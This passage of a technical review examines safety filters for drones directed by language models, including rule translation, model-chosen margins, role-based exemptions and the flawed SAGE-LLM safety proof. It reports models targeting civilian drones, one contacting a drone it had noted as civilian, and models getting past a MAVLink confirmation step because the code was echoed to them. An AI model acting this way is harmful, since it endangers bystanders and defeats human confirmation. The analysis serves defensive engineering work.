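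All these models are obsolete, but *UAVBench* (2025) has results for newer ones. Qwen3 235B did best on its questions about governance, ethics and security, averaging 82.7%, while GPT-5 Chat averaged 79.8%. The leading models scored 95% to 98% on cybersecurity but about 20 percentage points lower on mission rules and ethical decisions. These scores measure reasoning about scenarios, so they are not comparable with the collision rates above.

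Ordinary software can enforce several of the rules in the 2024 benchmark without a language model's judgement. The prompt gave the no-fly zone as a rectangle, the maximum altitude as 120 metres and the maximum speed as 44.7 m/s. But the flight function accepted speeds of up to 50 m/s, so the drone stayed within the speed limit only if the model requested a speed below it. Fixed limits like these kept every drone inside the permitted zone in the tests reported in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, even when the model tried to send it out.

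Fixed limits cover only the quantities they check. The benchmark's illegal instructions involve restricted zones, altitude, speed and flying over people. Uysal and colleagues offer PEACE's altitude band and geofence as a way to meet its compliance criterion. These can enforce altitude limits and keep the drone out of restricted zones that lie outside the fence, but they don't limit speed or detect people.

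### Turning written rules into constraints

Engineers can't write every rule in advance, because some depend on the place and the people in it. Feng and colleagues therefore let a user state rules in ordinary words while the robot is running. GPT-4o turns each rule into a short form with fields for the rule type, object, distance and maximum speeds. A vision system then finds the object and marks it on a map.

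The filter combines the rules with ordinary collision avoidance by taking the smallest safety margin:

$$l(x)=\min\big(l_{\text{collision}}(x),\ l_1(x),\ \dots,\ l_N(x)\big).$$

Each term is positive when the robot obeys the corresponding rule with some margin. The filter simulates 50 random command sequences, keeps the one with the largest worst-case margin and searches around it once more. If the planner's command would leave too little margin, the filter replaces it.

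Because l is a minimum, a new rule can lower it but never raise it, so even a badly translated rule can't switch off collision avoidance. The rule can still fail to do what the user wanted.

In 60 attempts at translating 12 instructions, GPT-4o produced a correct rule 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight. It never produced a wrong rule, but 12 instructions are a small sample. In simulation, the robot obeyed the rules 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of rule. These runs assumed perfect position data, and Feng and colleagues note that the filter does not formally guarantee that a safe command will exist at the next step.

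A mistranslated rule is dangerous because the filter enforces the error. Suppose the written rule is "stay below 400 feet" (about 122 metres) and the model loses the unit, so the filter keeps the drone below 400 metres instead. The barrier condition holds at every step and the logs contain no violation, but the drone may be flying at three times the legal altitude.

Vague rules leave more room for error. For instructions such as "be quiet around the bed", Feng and colleagues use a formula that the robot can satisfy by either staying away from the object or moving slowly near it. That is reasonable for a bed, but another of their test instructions warns that fruit can fall from the trees. The same formula would allow the robot to move slowly under the trees, which gives the fruit more time to hit it.

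Written law is often vague too. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses language models to convert German traffic law and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic. A formula needs numbers that the text may not contain. For example, "Do not fly over people" does not specify how far to the side of a person the drone must be. If the language model picks that distance, it is interpreting the law without having been asked to.

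A feasibility check won't catch a wrong rule that is easy to obey. Ping and colleagues' formulas can include no-fly zones and obstacle clearances. Their repair step leaves these safety requirements unchanged, but a translation error could weaken them before that step. It is safer to load no-fly zones directly from an official map than to pass them through a language model.

When a rule does need translating, an engineer can test the translation on flights already known to obey or break the rule. A flight at 150 metres should break the altitude rule above, so if the translated rule allows it, the translation is wrong. Showing the operator the forbidden area on a map also helps, since most people can judge a shaded region more easily than a formula.

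Such checks need an explicit rule. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead trains a single filter that takes the instruction as an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text) and adapts to it during operation. This avoids the limits of a fixed form but leaves the operator no written constraint to read before the flight.

### Margins chosen by the model

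In *LLM-Land*, Cai, Wu and Zhou (2025) let a small language model choose safety margins for a landing drone. A vision model describes the camera image in a sentence, and the software retrieves the three most relevant passages from a safety handbook. The language model reads these and outputs whether the obstacle can move and the minimum safe altitude. The safety buffers depend on the object, for example 3 metres for pedestrians and 5 metres for vehicles. A trajectory planner and a model predictive controller then exclude the unsafe region.

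In the main simulated test, a person walked unpredictably near the landing spot. A landing succeeded if the drone touched down within 0.5 metres of the target and never came within 1 metre of the person. Over 50 landings per system, the controller alone succeeded in 34%. Adding the language model without the handbook reduced this to 6%, while adding both the model and the handbook raised it to 96%. A language model that sets constraints without good information can therefore perform much worse than having no language model.

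The test doesn't show that the drone needs a language model to choose its margins. The controller used for comparison had no extra margin for people, and a fixed 3-metre margin around every obstacle might have worked as well.

This question is more pressing in the same group's follow-up, *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where the model chooses a box size once for each class of object, such as "person" or "truck", and the software reuses that answer. In 20 simulated flights through a town, there were 0.45 collision events per flight with this system, compared with 1.35 for a planner that ignored object classes. Average path length rose from 54.5 to 68.7 metres. There were too few crashes to compare (three without the system, one with it).

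The software never queried the language model during those flights because answers for every class the drone saw were already stored. The experiment therefore tested a fixed table that a model had filled in beforehand. This is a good design because an engineer can read and correct the table before take-off. Cai and colleagues leave tests on unfamiliar objects and a comparison with a human-written table to future work.

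An unfamiliar object would trigger a query in flight, and the checks on the answer are weak. If the answer has the wrong format, the software uses a cautious default box, but an answer in the correct format passes even if the box size is zero. If the model labels a person as unable to move, the software creates no box. The size is also easy to get wrong because it is the full width of the box, so a value of 3 metres leaves only 1.5 metres between the person's centre and the nearest side.

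When such an error removes the extra margin, the drone still has ordinary obstacle avoidance, but in the landing test that alone succeeded only 34% of the time. A fixed minimum would preserve more protection. The software can limit the model's margin m_model as follows:

$$m=\min\big(\max(m_{\text{model}},\,m_{\min}),\,m_{\max}\big).$$

The landing test suggests a value for m_min, since it counts anything within 1 metre of the person as a failure. Adding 0.25 metres for the drone's size and 0.5 metres for position error, as in earlier examples, gives 1.75 metres. The filter still has to add the distance for delay, braking and the person's own movement. The minimum must apply to every detected object, whatever its label, because the model may mislabel a person as a bush. The landing pad needs an exemption, which should apply only to a location that the operator fixes before the flight.

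The maximum m_max also matters, because without it the model could set a 500-metre margin around a pedestrian and prevent the drone from landing anywhere nearby.

Even a sensible increase can cause trouble in flight. Suppose the drone is 2 metres from a person when the model raises the margin from 1.75 to 3 metres. The drone is suddenly a metre inside the keep-out zone, and the barrier theorem covers only a drone that starts outside it. The software can avoid the jump by enlarging the zone gradually. If the radius D grows at the rate Ḋ, the barrier condition for h = d − D becomes

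$$\dot d \;\ge\; \dot D-\alpha\,(d-D).$$

A drone at the edge of the zone has to back away at least as fast as the zone grows. At 0.5 m/s, the zone takes 2.5 seconds to grow from 1.75 to 3 metres, which gives the drone time to retreat if there is free space behind it.

### A role that switches off a constraint

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more power over the filter. In its simulated game, four defending drones protect an area from one to four attackers. Every 3 or 5 seconds, a language model assigns each defender one of four roles: guard the perimeter, scout, join another defender in surrounding an attacker, or make physical contact with an attacker. A second language-model planner directs the attackers. Neither planner can see opponents outside its team's field of view.

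Each drone carries out its role independently. Model predictive control turns the role into a nominal acceleration, which a barrier filter then corrects. The filter applies the braking barrier to the distance and closing speed between two moving drones. It enforces this separation constraint between defenders in every role, and between a defender and the attackers unless the defender has the contact role.

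The model's choice of role therefore determines which constraints the filter enforces. Hobbs and colleagues claim that a verified filter guarantees safety whatever the planner does, but that guarantee no longer covers separation from other drones. If the model assigns the contact role by mistake, even a perfect filter will not prevent the collision, and the log will record no violation.

The scope of the exemption is also unclear. The model's instructions in the vision test limit it to the chosen target, but the filter, as described, removes the constraint entirely for that defender, so the exemption could cover any other drone nearby. The instructions let the model choose the target, but the controller is described as following the nearest attacker. If the software works as described, a defender could make contact with a drone that the model never selected.

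Acharya and colleagues first tested the planners with position and velocity data alone. Each language model played 40 games at each replanning interval.

| Planner | Breaches, replanning every 3 seconds | Breaches, replanning every 5 seconds | Games out of 80 that ran out of time | Games out of 80 that ended in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 35% | 28 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 45% | 12 | 28 |
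| GPT-5 Nano | 20% | 27.5% | 45 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 22.5% | 27 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 50% | 3 | 35 |
| Simple rule | 30% | 27.5% | 22 | 35 |

The comparison excluded a sixth model, Qwen3-30B, because 863 of its replies were unusable. After repeated failures, the software assigned every defender to guard the perimeter until the next planning cycle. This fallback is sound because it keeps the separation constraint in force, but only formatting errors trigger it.

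The attackers breached the area in 20% to 55% of games against the five remaining models and in 27.5% to 30% against the simple rule, which assigns roles by distance. The language models evidently gave no consistent advantage over the rule. The breach rates are a weak basis for ranking the models, because each model directed both teams and a low rate may come from good defenders or cautious attackers. GPT-5 Nano had the fewest breaches, but more than half of its games ran out of time.

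None of these numbers measure how well the safety filter works. A game also ends if two defenders collide or a solver fails, but Acharya and colleagues don't report how often either happened. Of the 400 games with the five language models, 149 ended in a breach and 115 ran out of time. The other 136 include successful defences as well as any collisions, solver failures and failed calls to the model, so the filter could have failed in many of them or in none.

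Those counts also matter because the filter allows slack with a quadratic penalty, so it may break a separation constraint even when a safe command exists. The paper doesn't report how much slack the filter used, and the main comparison included no games without the filter. The simulation is also simple by design, with two-dimensional motion, perfect sensing within view and no wind or communication delay. Acharya and colleagues do not claim that it represents real flights.

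### Harmless drones as targets

In a second experiment, the planner also had to identify the objects it detected. Each object had a 70% chance of being hostile, 15% of being a bird and 15% of being a civilian drone. Three vision-language models received a picture of each detected object and assigned roles as before.

The models almost never sent defenders after birds, with at most one case in 240 games. All three sent defenders after civilian drones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 134 times in 80 games. If this figure counts assignments in every planning cycle, it could include the same mistake several times. Acharya and colleagues don't report how many civilian drones the defenders hit.

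Claude Haiku 4.5 would have made at least two of the decisions even with better vision, so poor recognition was not the only cause. In one case, it noted that a drone had civilian markings, called the identification uncertain and then assigned the contact role anyway to resolve the uncertainty. In another, it correctly called a drone harmless but still sent two defenders to surround it.

Software couldn't easily have caught these contradictions, because the reply format contains only a role, a target and a sentence of explanation, with no field for the type of object. If that field were added, a one-line check could reject the contact role for anything the model labels civilian or uncertain. The check wouldn't help when the model confidently mislabels an object, so removing a separation constraint needs confirmation from outside the model.

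### What the model may change

The model can safely have more freedom to add constraints than to remove them. If the engineer fixes a set of permitted states and the model can only add conditions, the drone's safe set is the part of the engineer's set that also meets the model's conditions. The engineer's limits therefore hold whatever the model adds, provided the filter can still find a command that satisfies every constraint.

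| Constraint | Who sets it | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal altitude, speed and no-fly zones | The operator, from official data | Choose stricter limits for a mission |
| Minimum distance from any object | The engineer | Ask for more distance, up to a maximum |
| Rules in the user's instructions | The user, after checking the translation | Translate and add rules, but not delete them |
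| Permission to touch or closely approach an object | A named person | Request permission |
| Order of importance when rules conflict | The engineer and operator, before flight | Nothing |

Adding constraints can also make a task harder to complete. In Feng and colleagues' tests with vague instructions, the robot always obeyed the rule but reached its goal in only 60% of runs. A malicious instruction could surround the drone with forbidden areas until it can't move. Limiting the number and size of the model's rules reduces that risk. The software should also check that a new rule leaves a route to a landing site before accepting it.

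Feng and colleagues' system limits the number of active rules, so the engineer has to decide what happens when the list is full. Refusing the new rule and telling the user is safer than dropping the oldest rule, which would let a user remove "keep away from the stairs" by adding enough other rules.

The model must not be able to set or change the rules' order of importance, because that order determines which rule the drone breaks when it can't obey them all. Moving "stay away from people" below "stay inside the geofence" has no effect on most flights, but when the two conflict, it has the same effect as deleting the rule about people. The engineer knows which combinations of rules the drone can satisfy, and the operator is responsible for the flight, so they should agree on the order beforehand. Rules added by the model should rank below all the fixed ones.

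Some missions require an exception, such as when an inspection drone has to touch a bridge to measure the thickness of the steel. The permission should cover one object and one drone, and expire after a set time. The drone should still keep the required separation from everything else. If the permission expires while the drone is close to the object, it needs a planned way to back off, because it can't regain the required separation instantly.

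The permission also has to arrive through a channel that the model can't use. Some models passed the MAVLink interface's confirmation procedure because the server included the confirmation code in its reply to the model. The developers conclude that a dangerous command needs a second step outside that channel, but they have not built one yet. A button on the operator's controller would work, as long as no tool call can trigger it.

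## Pursuing one drone among obstacles: the SAGE-LLM study

In *SAGE-LLM*, published in February 2026, a language model directs a single drone that has to intercept another drone without coming too close to obstacles, whereas Acharya and colleagues study teams. According to the abstract, the method provides "provable safety certification" for the language model's outputs. In experiments with and without the safety filter, the filter clearly helps, but violations continue with it on. A valid proof should rule out these violations, and the paper's proof has gaps.

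### A direction, a cone and two controllers

A language model plans the pursuit by choosing a direction in words, such as "up and to the left". Because such a phrase covers a range of headings, the software converts it into a cone of possible directions and checks the cone against the obstacles. If the check passes, a learned controller flies the drone. If it fails, a second language-model controller takes over and tries to avoid the obstacles.

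Before the planner answers, the software looks up relevant entries in a knowledge base and adds them to the prompt. The entries form a graph with a star-shaped hierarchy and contain domain knowledge that a general-purpose model may lack. This retrieval is meant to improve tactics and has no part in the safety proof.

Widening the direction into a cone is a sensible idea. Let v be the drone's speed, φ the angle between the chosen direction and the direction to the obstacle, and θ the half-angle of the cone. The highest closing speed anywhere in the cone is

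$$s_{\max} = v\cos\big(\max\{0,\ \varphi-\theta\}\big).$$

Suppose the drone flies at 200 m/s, φ is 30°, θ is 20°, and a barrier permits a closing speed of up to 180 m/s. The closing speed is 173 m/s in the chosen direction, which passes, and 197 m/s at the edge of the cone nearest the obstacle, which fails. The cone check therefore catches a risk that checking only the chosen direction would miss, provided it uses the worst direction in the cone. Averaging the closing speeds at the nearest and farthest edges gives 163 m/s, which would pass.

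### The fallback is also a language model

A fallback is normally the part of a system engineers trust most. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. One requires extensive verification of the backup controller. The other allows an unverified backup because the software simulates it during operation and always keeps a safe trajectory ready. A language model that starts planning an escape only after the check has failed fits neither approach.

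According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the safety theorem holds for any fallback, provided the monitor can accurately predict whether that fallback will keep the system safe. The monitor can simulate the outcome of a braking manoeuvre, but if the fallback is a language model, it would have to predict answers the model has not yet generated.

Using a language model as the fallback also adds the model's response time to the filter's delay. The fastest median decision time in the tests of the MAVLink interface was 0.65 seconds, and at 200 m/s the drone covers 130 metres in that time. *SAGE-LLM* lists computational efficiency for real-time use on small onboard computers as future work.

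The argument for using a language model here is that it might handle a threat nobody planned for, which could be useful when choosing a tactic. But avoiding a sphere at a known position is a geometry problem, and a short formula solves it faster and in the same way every time.

### Averaging barriers can hide a violation

*SAGE-LLM* calls its check a fuzzy control barrier function. In fuzzy control, several rules can apply at once, each to some degree, and the controller blends them using weights between 0 and 1. A barrier blended in this way is a weighted average of the individual barriers:

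$$\bar h(x)=\sum_i w_i\,h_i(x),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

If one barrier is −1 and another is +3, their equal-weight average is +1, which is positive even though the drone is violating a constraint. The result also depends on the weights. With weights of 0.9 on the violated barrier and 0.1 on the other, the average is −0.6, so the same position fails.

For example, suppose a corridor has walls at x = 0 and x = 4 metres, with barriers h₁ = x and h₂ = 4 − x. The average of the two barriers is 2 at every position, even 10 metres outside the corridor. A proof that this average never becomes negative would be correct, but it would not show that the drone stays between the walls.

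Molnar and Ames (2023) explain in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* that a drone satisfies all its constraints exactly when its smallest barrier value is non-negative. If two barriers have values of −1 and +3, the minimum is −1, so the drone violates a constraint.

### Averaging commands creates untested combinations

Blending the commands causes a separate problem. Suppose each rule i has its own barrier h_i and its own command u_i, and the drone flies the weighted average of the commands. For a control-affine model with fixed weights, the averaged barrier changes at the rate

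$$\dot{\bar h}=\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,\dot h_i(x,u_j).$$

If the software tests each command only against the barrier for its own rule, it covers only the terms with i = j. The other terms describe how one rule's command affects another rule's barrier.

These cross terms can make the averaged barrier fall even when each command passes the check for its own barrier. Suppose the system is ẋ = u, with h₁ = x and h₂ = −10x, and let x = 0. Both barriers are then zero, so neither is allowed to fall. The command u₁ = 100 makes h₁ rise at 100 per second, and u₂ = 0 leaves h₂ unchanged, so both commands pass. With equal weights, the system executes u = 50. The averaged barrier is −4.5x, which then falls at 225 per second.

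The blend is unsafe because u₁ was not tested against h₂, which falls at 1,000 per second under that command. The command u = 0 would have satisfied both barriers. The example is artificial because x = 0 is the only state that meets both constraints, but it still shows that passing the separate tests does not guarantee a safe blend.

Researchers in fuzzy control have dealt with this double sum for decades. Kim and Lee (2021), in *Relaxed Conditions for Parameterized Linear Matrix Inequality*, study it in stability proofs, where the simplest sufficient condition tests every pair of i and j. Less strict conditions, going back to at least 2001, test the two cross terms of each pair together. A barrier proof needs similar conditions. If the weights change during flight, the proof must also include the term Σẇᵢhᵢ, because the average can then change even if the drone doesn't move.

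### A safe next position is not enough

The published check also tests a predicted position. This test is weaker than the barrier condition because the drone can be at a safe position but moving too fast to avoid the obstacle.

Suppose a drone flies at 200 m/s straight towards the centre of a keep-out zone with a radius of 1,000 metres. It can turn with a sideways acceleration of 40 m/s² (about 4 g), so its turning circle also has a radius of 1,000 metres. To stay outside a zone of radius R with a turning radius r, it must begin its turn at a distance of at least

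$$\sqrt{R^2+2Rr}\approx 1{,}732\ \text{metres}$$

from the centre. A check that predicts the position one second ahead rejects the plan only once the drone is within 1,200 metres. Even with an immediate turn at full strength, the drone then passes 562 metres from the centre, which is 438 metres inside the zone. Every earlier check had passed, and each was right about the next position.

A filter that looks one step ahead can be sound if it checks the whole predicted state, including speed and heading, against a set of recoverable states. The Simplex filter in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) can work this way.

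*ReSwitch* (2026) shows how much the timing of the takeover matters. It simulates a fast pursuer that has one learned controller for the chase, another for recovery, and a learned detector that predicts danger some steps ahead. The study tested each method on 50,000 flights, 5,000 with each of ten separately trained versions.

| When recovery begins | Flights with a capture | Flights without a collision or boundary violation | Average time steps to capture |
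|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the detector reports danger | 53.2% | 94.8% | 123.5 |
| At a random time predicted to be recoverable | 58.4% | 87.9% | Not stated |
| At the latest time predicted to be recoverable | 61.7% | 84.3% | 93.1 |
| At the recoverable time with the best prospects for the chase | 74.1% | 92.7% | 85.4 |

Waiting until the last moment to switch made the drone less safe, although the software had predicted a successful recovery each time. Those predictions depended on learned models of the danger and the opponent, so they were sometimes wrong. Switching at once was the safest option but missed many captures. The results are for a different system from *SAGE-LLM*, but they suggest that a check that triggers late makes a drone less safe.

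### What would repair the proof

*SAGE-LLM* refers readers to an appendix, but the published text ends with the list of references. The equations in the main text therefore have to support the proof, and they don't. The following assumptions and changes would repair it:

- The filter enforces every barrier separately, or uses their minimum instead of their average.
- It tests every command that may go into the blend against every barrier.
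- The barriers account for the drone's speed and its turning limits, and some command within those limits always satisfies all of them.
- The learned controller's actual commands stay within the range that the filter has tested.
- The checks run often enough, with margins for delay and for movement between checks.
- The drone starts in the safe set, and the fallback can keep it there.

The second condition is enough to solve the problem of cross terms. In a control-affine model, ḣ_i depends linearly on the command, apart from a constant. If every u_j satisfies the condition for h_i, then so does any weighted average:

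$$\dot h_i\Big(x,\sum_j w_j u_j\Big)=\sum_j w_j\,\dot h_i(x,u_j)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h_i(x)\big).$$

This result is useful for a cone of directions because the filter can enclose all the commands the cone allows in a flat-sided shape and test only that shape's corners.

The plain minimum has a kink wherever the nearest obstacle changes, which can make the filter's command jump. Molnar and Ames smooth it with

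$$h(x)=-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-\kappa h_i(x)} ,$$

which is never above the true minimum and never more than ln(N)/κ below it. For −1 and +3 with κ = 1, it gives −1.02, so the violation remains visible. Derajić combines learned barriers in the same way. The engineer still has to show that the smoothed function is a valid barrier.

The fallback's safety must be justified separately. Wang and colleagues present a theorem that requires the system to start in a set where the fallback can keep it safe. It also requires the filter to reject any action that fails the monitor when the fallback passes. A language model could still supply the fallback if the software asked for an escape route in advance, simulated it to a safe end such as a clear holding circle, and stored it.

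The check also covers a direction, not the commands the learned controller sends to the drone. If the controller cuts a corner to catch the target, the drone may leave the cone that passed the check.

With these repairs, the proof would be an ordinary barrier proof, and the fuzzy weights would affect only how the drone flies within its limits.

### A target that flies straight

The tests took place in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator from NVIDIA. In the first, the target flew in a straight line at constant speed among five spherical obstacles. *SAGE-LLM* compares its system with four reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward.

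The simplest method is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trained without any safety constraint. A second method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the drone collides. The primal-dual method adjusts the weight of the safety constraint during training. The fourth, MSMAR-RL, comes from the same research group and has one learned policy for pursuit and another for recovery. A network predicts danger several steps ahead and selects which policy controls the drone.

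| Method | Successful pursuits | Safe time steps | Flights without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE-LLM | 90% | 99.73% | 92% |
| MSMAR-RL | 64% | 98.29% | 80% |
| Penalty for collisions | 56% | 92.93% | 60% |
| DDPG, no safety constraint | 92% | 90.57% | 52% |
| Primal-dual | 60% | 97.52% | 48% |

*SAGE-LLM* nearly matched the success rate of unconstrained learning while cutting the share of unsafe time steps from 9.43% to 0.27%. This is a strong result, since every other method with a safety mechanism lowered the success rate by at least 28 percentage points.

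The percentage of safe steps can make a system look safer than it is. A drone that spends one second too close to a building in a 200-second flight scores 99.5%, but it may crash in that second. The share of flights without any violation is more informative. In the easiest test, 8% of flights broke the safety rule at least once.

*SAGE-LLM* uses measures introduced in *MSMAR-RL* (Zhao, Zhao and Li, 2025), which counts the drone as in danger when it is within 1,000 metres of an obstacle. Its target function treats 300 metres as close enough to complete the pursuit. If *SAGE-LLM* kept these distances, a violation means only that the drone came within 1,000 metres of an obstacle, and many violations may have been harmless. The results don't include how close the drone came to obstacles or how often it collided.

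With those distances, some pursuits cannot be both successful and safe. If the target stays within 700 metres of an obstacle, any pursuer within 300 metres of the target is also within 1,000 metres of the obstacle. A clever target could deliberately stay that close to an obstacle to avoid capture, but one that flies straight would do so only by chance.

### How strong the comparison is

The baselines' results depend heavily on how they are trained and tested. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, training with a collision penalty made the drone so cautious that it never caught its target and never broke the safety rule. In *SAGE-LLM*, a method of the same kind succeeded in 56% of flights and was safe in only 92.93% of time steps. MSMAR-RL was more consistent. In the earlier study, 61.91% of its pursuits succeeded and 80.95% of its flights had no violations.

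Zhao and colleagues trained their pursuit policy for 15,000 steps, with at most 200 steps per flight. Isaac Gym can run many simulations in parallel, so the policy may have had much more experience than 15,000 steps in a single simulation would provide. But reinforcement learning often improves with longer training, and the comparison doesn't show how well a thoroughly trained policy would do.

The published code for *MSMAR-RL* at least lets others examine that baseline. It prints the drone's distance to each obstacle and saves the flight path for replay, so anyone can count violations with a different margin.

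A more serious gap is that all four baselines are learned policies, and none is a conventional pursuit controller with a standard barrier filter, given the same obstacle positions. Such a controller might commit fewer violations than any system in the table, because the target flies straight and the obstacles are spheres. The results therefore show that *SAGE-LLM* beats these learned policies, but not that the drone needs a language model.

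### New layouts, numbers and shapes

The second experiment tests how the methods cope with new scenes. The researchers trained the learned policies and built the knowledge base using five spherical obstacles in a fixed layout and a target that actively evades. Then, without further training, they placed the obstacles at random, used three or eight instead of five, or mixed in cylinders.

With random positions, *SAGE-LLM* had a slightly lower success rate than unconstrained DDPG but was much safer. With more obstacles, it still succeeded relatively often and stayed safe in a high share of steps, while most of the safe-learning methods succeeded much less often. With cylinders, it also stayed safe in a high share of steps.

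In a later experiment with random positions, using Alibaba's large model Qwen-max, 80% of pursuits succeeded, 99.68% of steps were safe and 85% of flights had no violation. The corresponding figures in the first test were higher, at 90%, 99.73% and 92%. The layout and the target's behaviour may both have differed between the two tests, so the new positions may not be the only cause of the drop.

These tests support using a separate filter. A learned policy needs training on similar layouts to handle a new one, whereas a barrier needs only the distance to each obstacle. Cylinders are therefore an easier test for a barrier than for a learned policy, as long as the software knows their shape. None of the three changes tests whether the drone can detect an unfamiliar obstacle.

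### With and without the filter

The most useful experiment switches the filter and the knowledge retrieval on and off separately.

| Filter | Retrieval | Successful pursuits | Safe time steps | Flights without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 50% | 98.81% | 60% |
| On | Off | 55% | 99.05% | 90% |
| Off | On | 70% | 97.12% | 45% |
| On | On | 80% | 99.68% | 85% |

The filter raised the share of violation-free flights from 60% to 90% without retrieval and from 45% to 85% with it. Without the filter, retrieval made the drone better at catching its target but less safe, probably because the retrieved tactics led to more aggressive flying. With the filter on, retrieval raised the success rate by 25 percentage points and lowered the share of violation-free flights by only 5 points.

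The filter's lower success rate without retrieval is more likely due to the missing retrieval than to excessive caution, which is the explanation *SAGE-LLM* gives. The table does not support that explanation, because adding the filter raised the success rate both without retrieval (from 50% to 55%) and with it (from 70% to 80%).

Without retrieval, the filter cut the share of flights with a violation from 40% to 10%, but the share of unsafe steps fell only from 1.19% to 0.95%. If all flights were about the same length, the flights with a violation were unsafe for 3% of their time without the filter and 9.5% with it. The filter may have prevented the brief violations but failed to get the drone out of the long ones. With retrieval, though, this figure fell from 5.2% without the filter to 2.1% with it, so the pattern isn't consistent.

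It could also be chance. All the success and violation-free rates in this table are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 flights per row. If each row does represent 20 flights, the 10% is two flights, and a single bad flight could produce the 9.5%. The filter's main effect would be six or eight more violation-free flights out of 20, which is harder to attribute to chance. The next section covers confidence intervals for samples this small.

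Switching off the filter presumably also disables the second language model, because the filter activates it. The experiment would therefore measure their combined effect. It doesn't include a version in which a simple rule, such as turning away from the nearest obstacle, replaces the second model. That comparison would show whether a language model is any good as a fallback.

### Changing the language model

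If a filter guarantees safety whatever the planner does, changing the language model should affect the drone's success but not its safety. *SAGE-LLM* tests this with six language models and randomly placed obstacles. The numbers in the Qwen3 models' names give their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Language model | Successful pursuits | Safe time steps | Flights without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
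| GLM-4.5 | 75% | 99.71% | 85% |
| Qwen-max | 80% | 99.68% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 99.51% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32b | 75% | 99.13% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235b | 70% | 99.11% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8b | 50% | 98.55% | 65% |

*SAGE-LLM* interprets the results as evidence that safety no longer depends on the model's reasoning ability. With the filter on, every model's share of safe steps is above 98.5%, but the unfiltered system without retrieval scored 98.81%, higher than the smallest model with the filter. The share of unsafe steps also varies fivefold between models, from 0.29% with GLM-4.5 to 1.45% with Qwen3-8b.

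The share of violation-free flights ranges from 65% to 85%. Some of that spread could be chance, since one flight would change a result by 5 percentage points if each model flew 20, but no model came close to 100%. In a simulator, a valid guarantee should prevent every violation if the filter has the true obstacle positions and a correct model of the drone, and the drone starts in the safe set. The violations mean that at least one of these conditions did not hold or that the guarantee is invalid. Random placement may have started some flights in states where a violation was unavoidable, but the results don't separate those flights from the others.

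The filter prevented most of the violations that would otherwise have occurred, without reducing the success rate, so an engineer could reasonably use it as an extra layer of protection. But an engineer who replaced Qwen-max with Qwen3-8b to save computing power would have to test the drone's safety again, which would be unnecessary with a proven filter.

The results also can't show which part of the system caused the differences. Changing the language model probably changes both the planner and the fallback, so a weak model may choose worse directions and worse escape manoeuvres. Testing all six planners with the same verified avoidance manoeuvre would separate the two effects. If the safety differences disappeared, the language-model fallback would be the cause, and if they remained, the check would be letting unsafe directions through.

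## Judging a safety claim from tests and standards

"The filter keeps the drone safe" can mean that the drone never breaks its safety rules while certain assumptions hold, whatever the planner does. It can also mean that one drone with one planner rarely broke those rules in a set of tests. The first claim needs a proof and evidence for each assumption, and the second needs enough test flights. SAGE-LLM's abstract makes the first claim, but its experiments can support only the second.

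A language model can do well on benchmarks while the system around it still breaks its operating limits, as Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They recommend writing down what each component assumes about its inputs and what conditions its outputs should satisfy.

### From a claim to its evidence

An assessor can start by rewriting the claim so that a single flight could disprove it. One such claim is "In winds of up to 8 m/s, the drone's centre stays at least 1.75 metres from every person, provided nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, whatever the planner outputs." This version states a distance and the conditions under which it holds. It does not guarantee that the drone will finish its mission.

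The next step is to list the assumptions and ask for evidence on each.

| Assumption | Evidence to ask for | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone moves as the model predicts | Logs of predicted and actual braking, with full payload and in the strongest permitted wind | A longer stopping distance than predicted |
| A safe command always exists | A proof, or a verified escape from every state the filter accepts | One reachable state without a solution |
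| Position and obstacle data are correct within a stated error | A comparison with independent measurements, and a count of missed objects | A larger error, or an object with no estimate at all |
| The filter acts in time | The longest delay from sensor to motor, with the computer fully loaded | A report that gives only the average delay |
| The constraints cover the hazards | A list of hazards for this mission, with the constraint for each | A hazard without a constraint |
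| The planner can't alter the filter | Separate hardware or memory, and a list of every setting the planner can change | A role or tool call that removes a constraint |

If one row has no evidence, the proof may still be correct, but nobody knows whether it applies to this drone. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses a similar method for software that lines an aircraft up with a runway, building its safety case from arguments with explicit premises.

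### What to measure

Six measurements cover most of what an assessor needs from a set of test flights.

| Measurement | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Flights with at least one collision, and the impact speed | A rate per time step depends on how long the flights are |
| Smallest clearance | The lowest value in every flight | An average hides the worst flight |
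| Interventions | How often the filter changed the command, and by how much | A low figure may mean the tests hardly used the filter |
| No safe command | Steps and flights without a solution, or with slack above zero | A low count doesn't rule out collisions |
| Fallback outcomes | Whether the drone resumed, landed, got stuck or crashed | An activation is not a success in itself |
| Mission success | Flights that finished the task without breaking a rule | Some papers ignore collisions here, as ASMA's does |

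The measurements only make sense together. A drone that never leaves the ground has no collisions and excellent clearance.

The share of safe time steps is a poor substitute for any of them. Let q be the share of unsafe steps, T the number of steps per flight and L the average number of unsafe steps in a flight that has any. The share of flights with a violation is then

$$\frac{qT}{L}.$$

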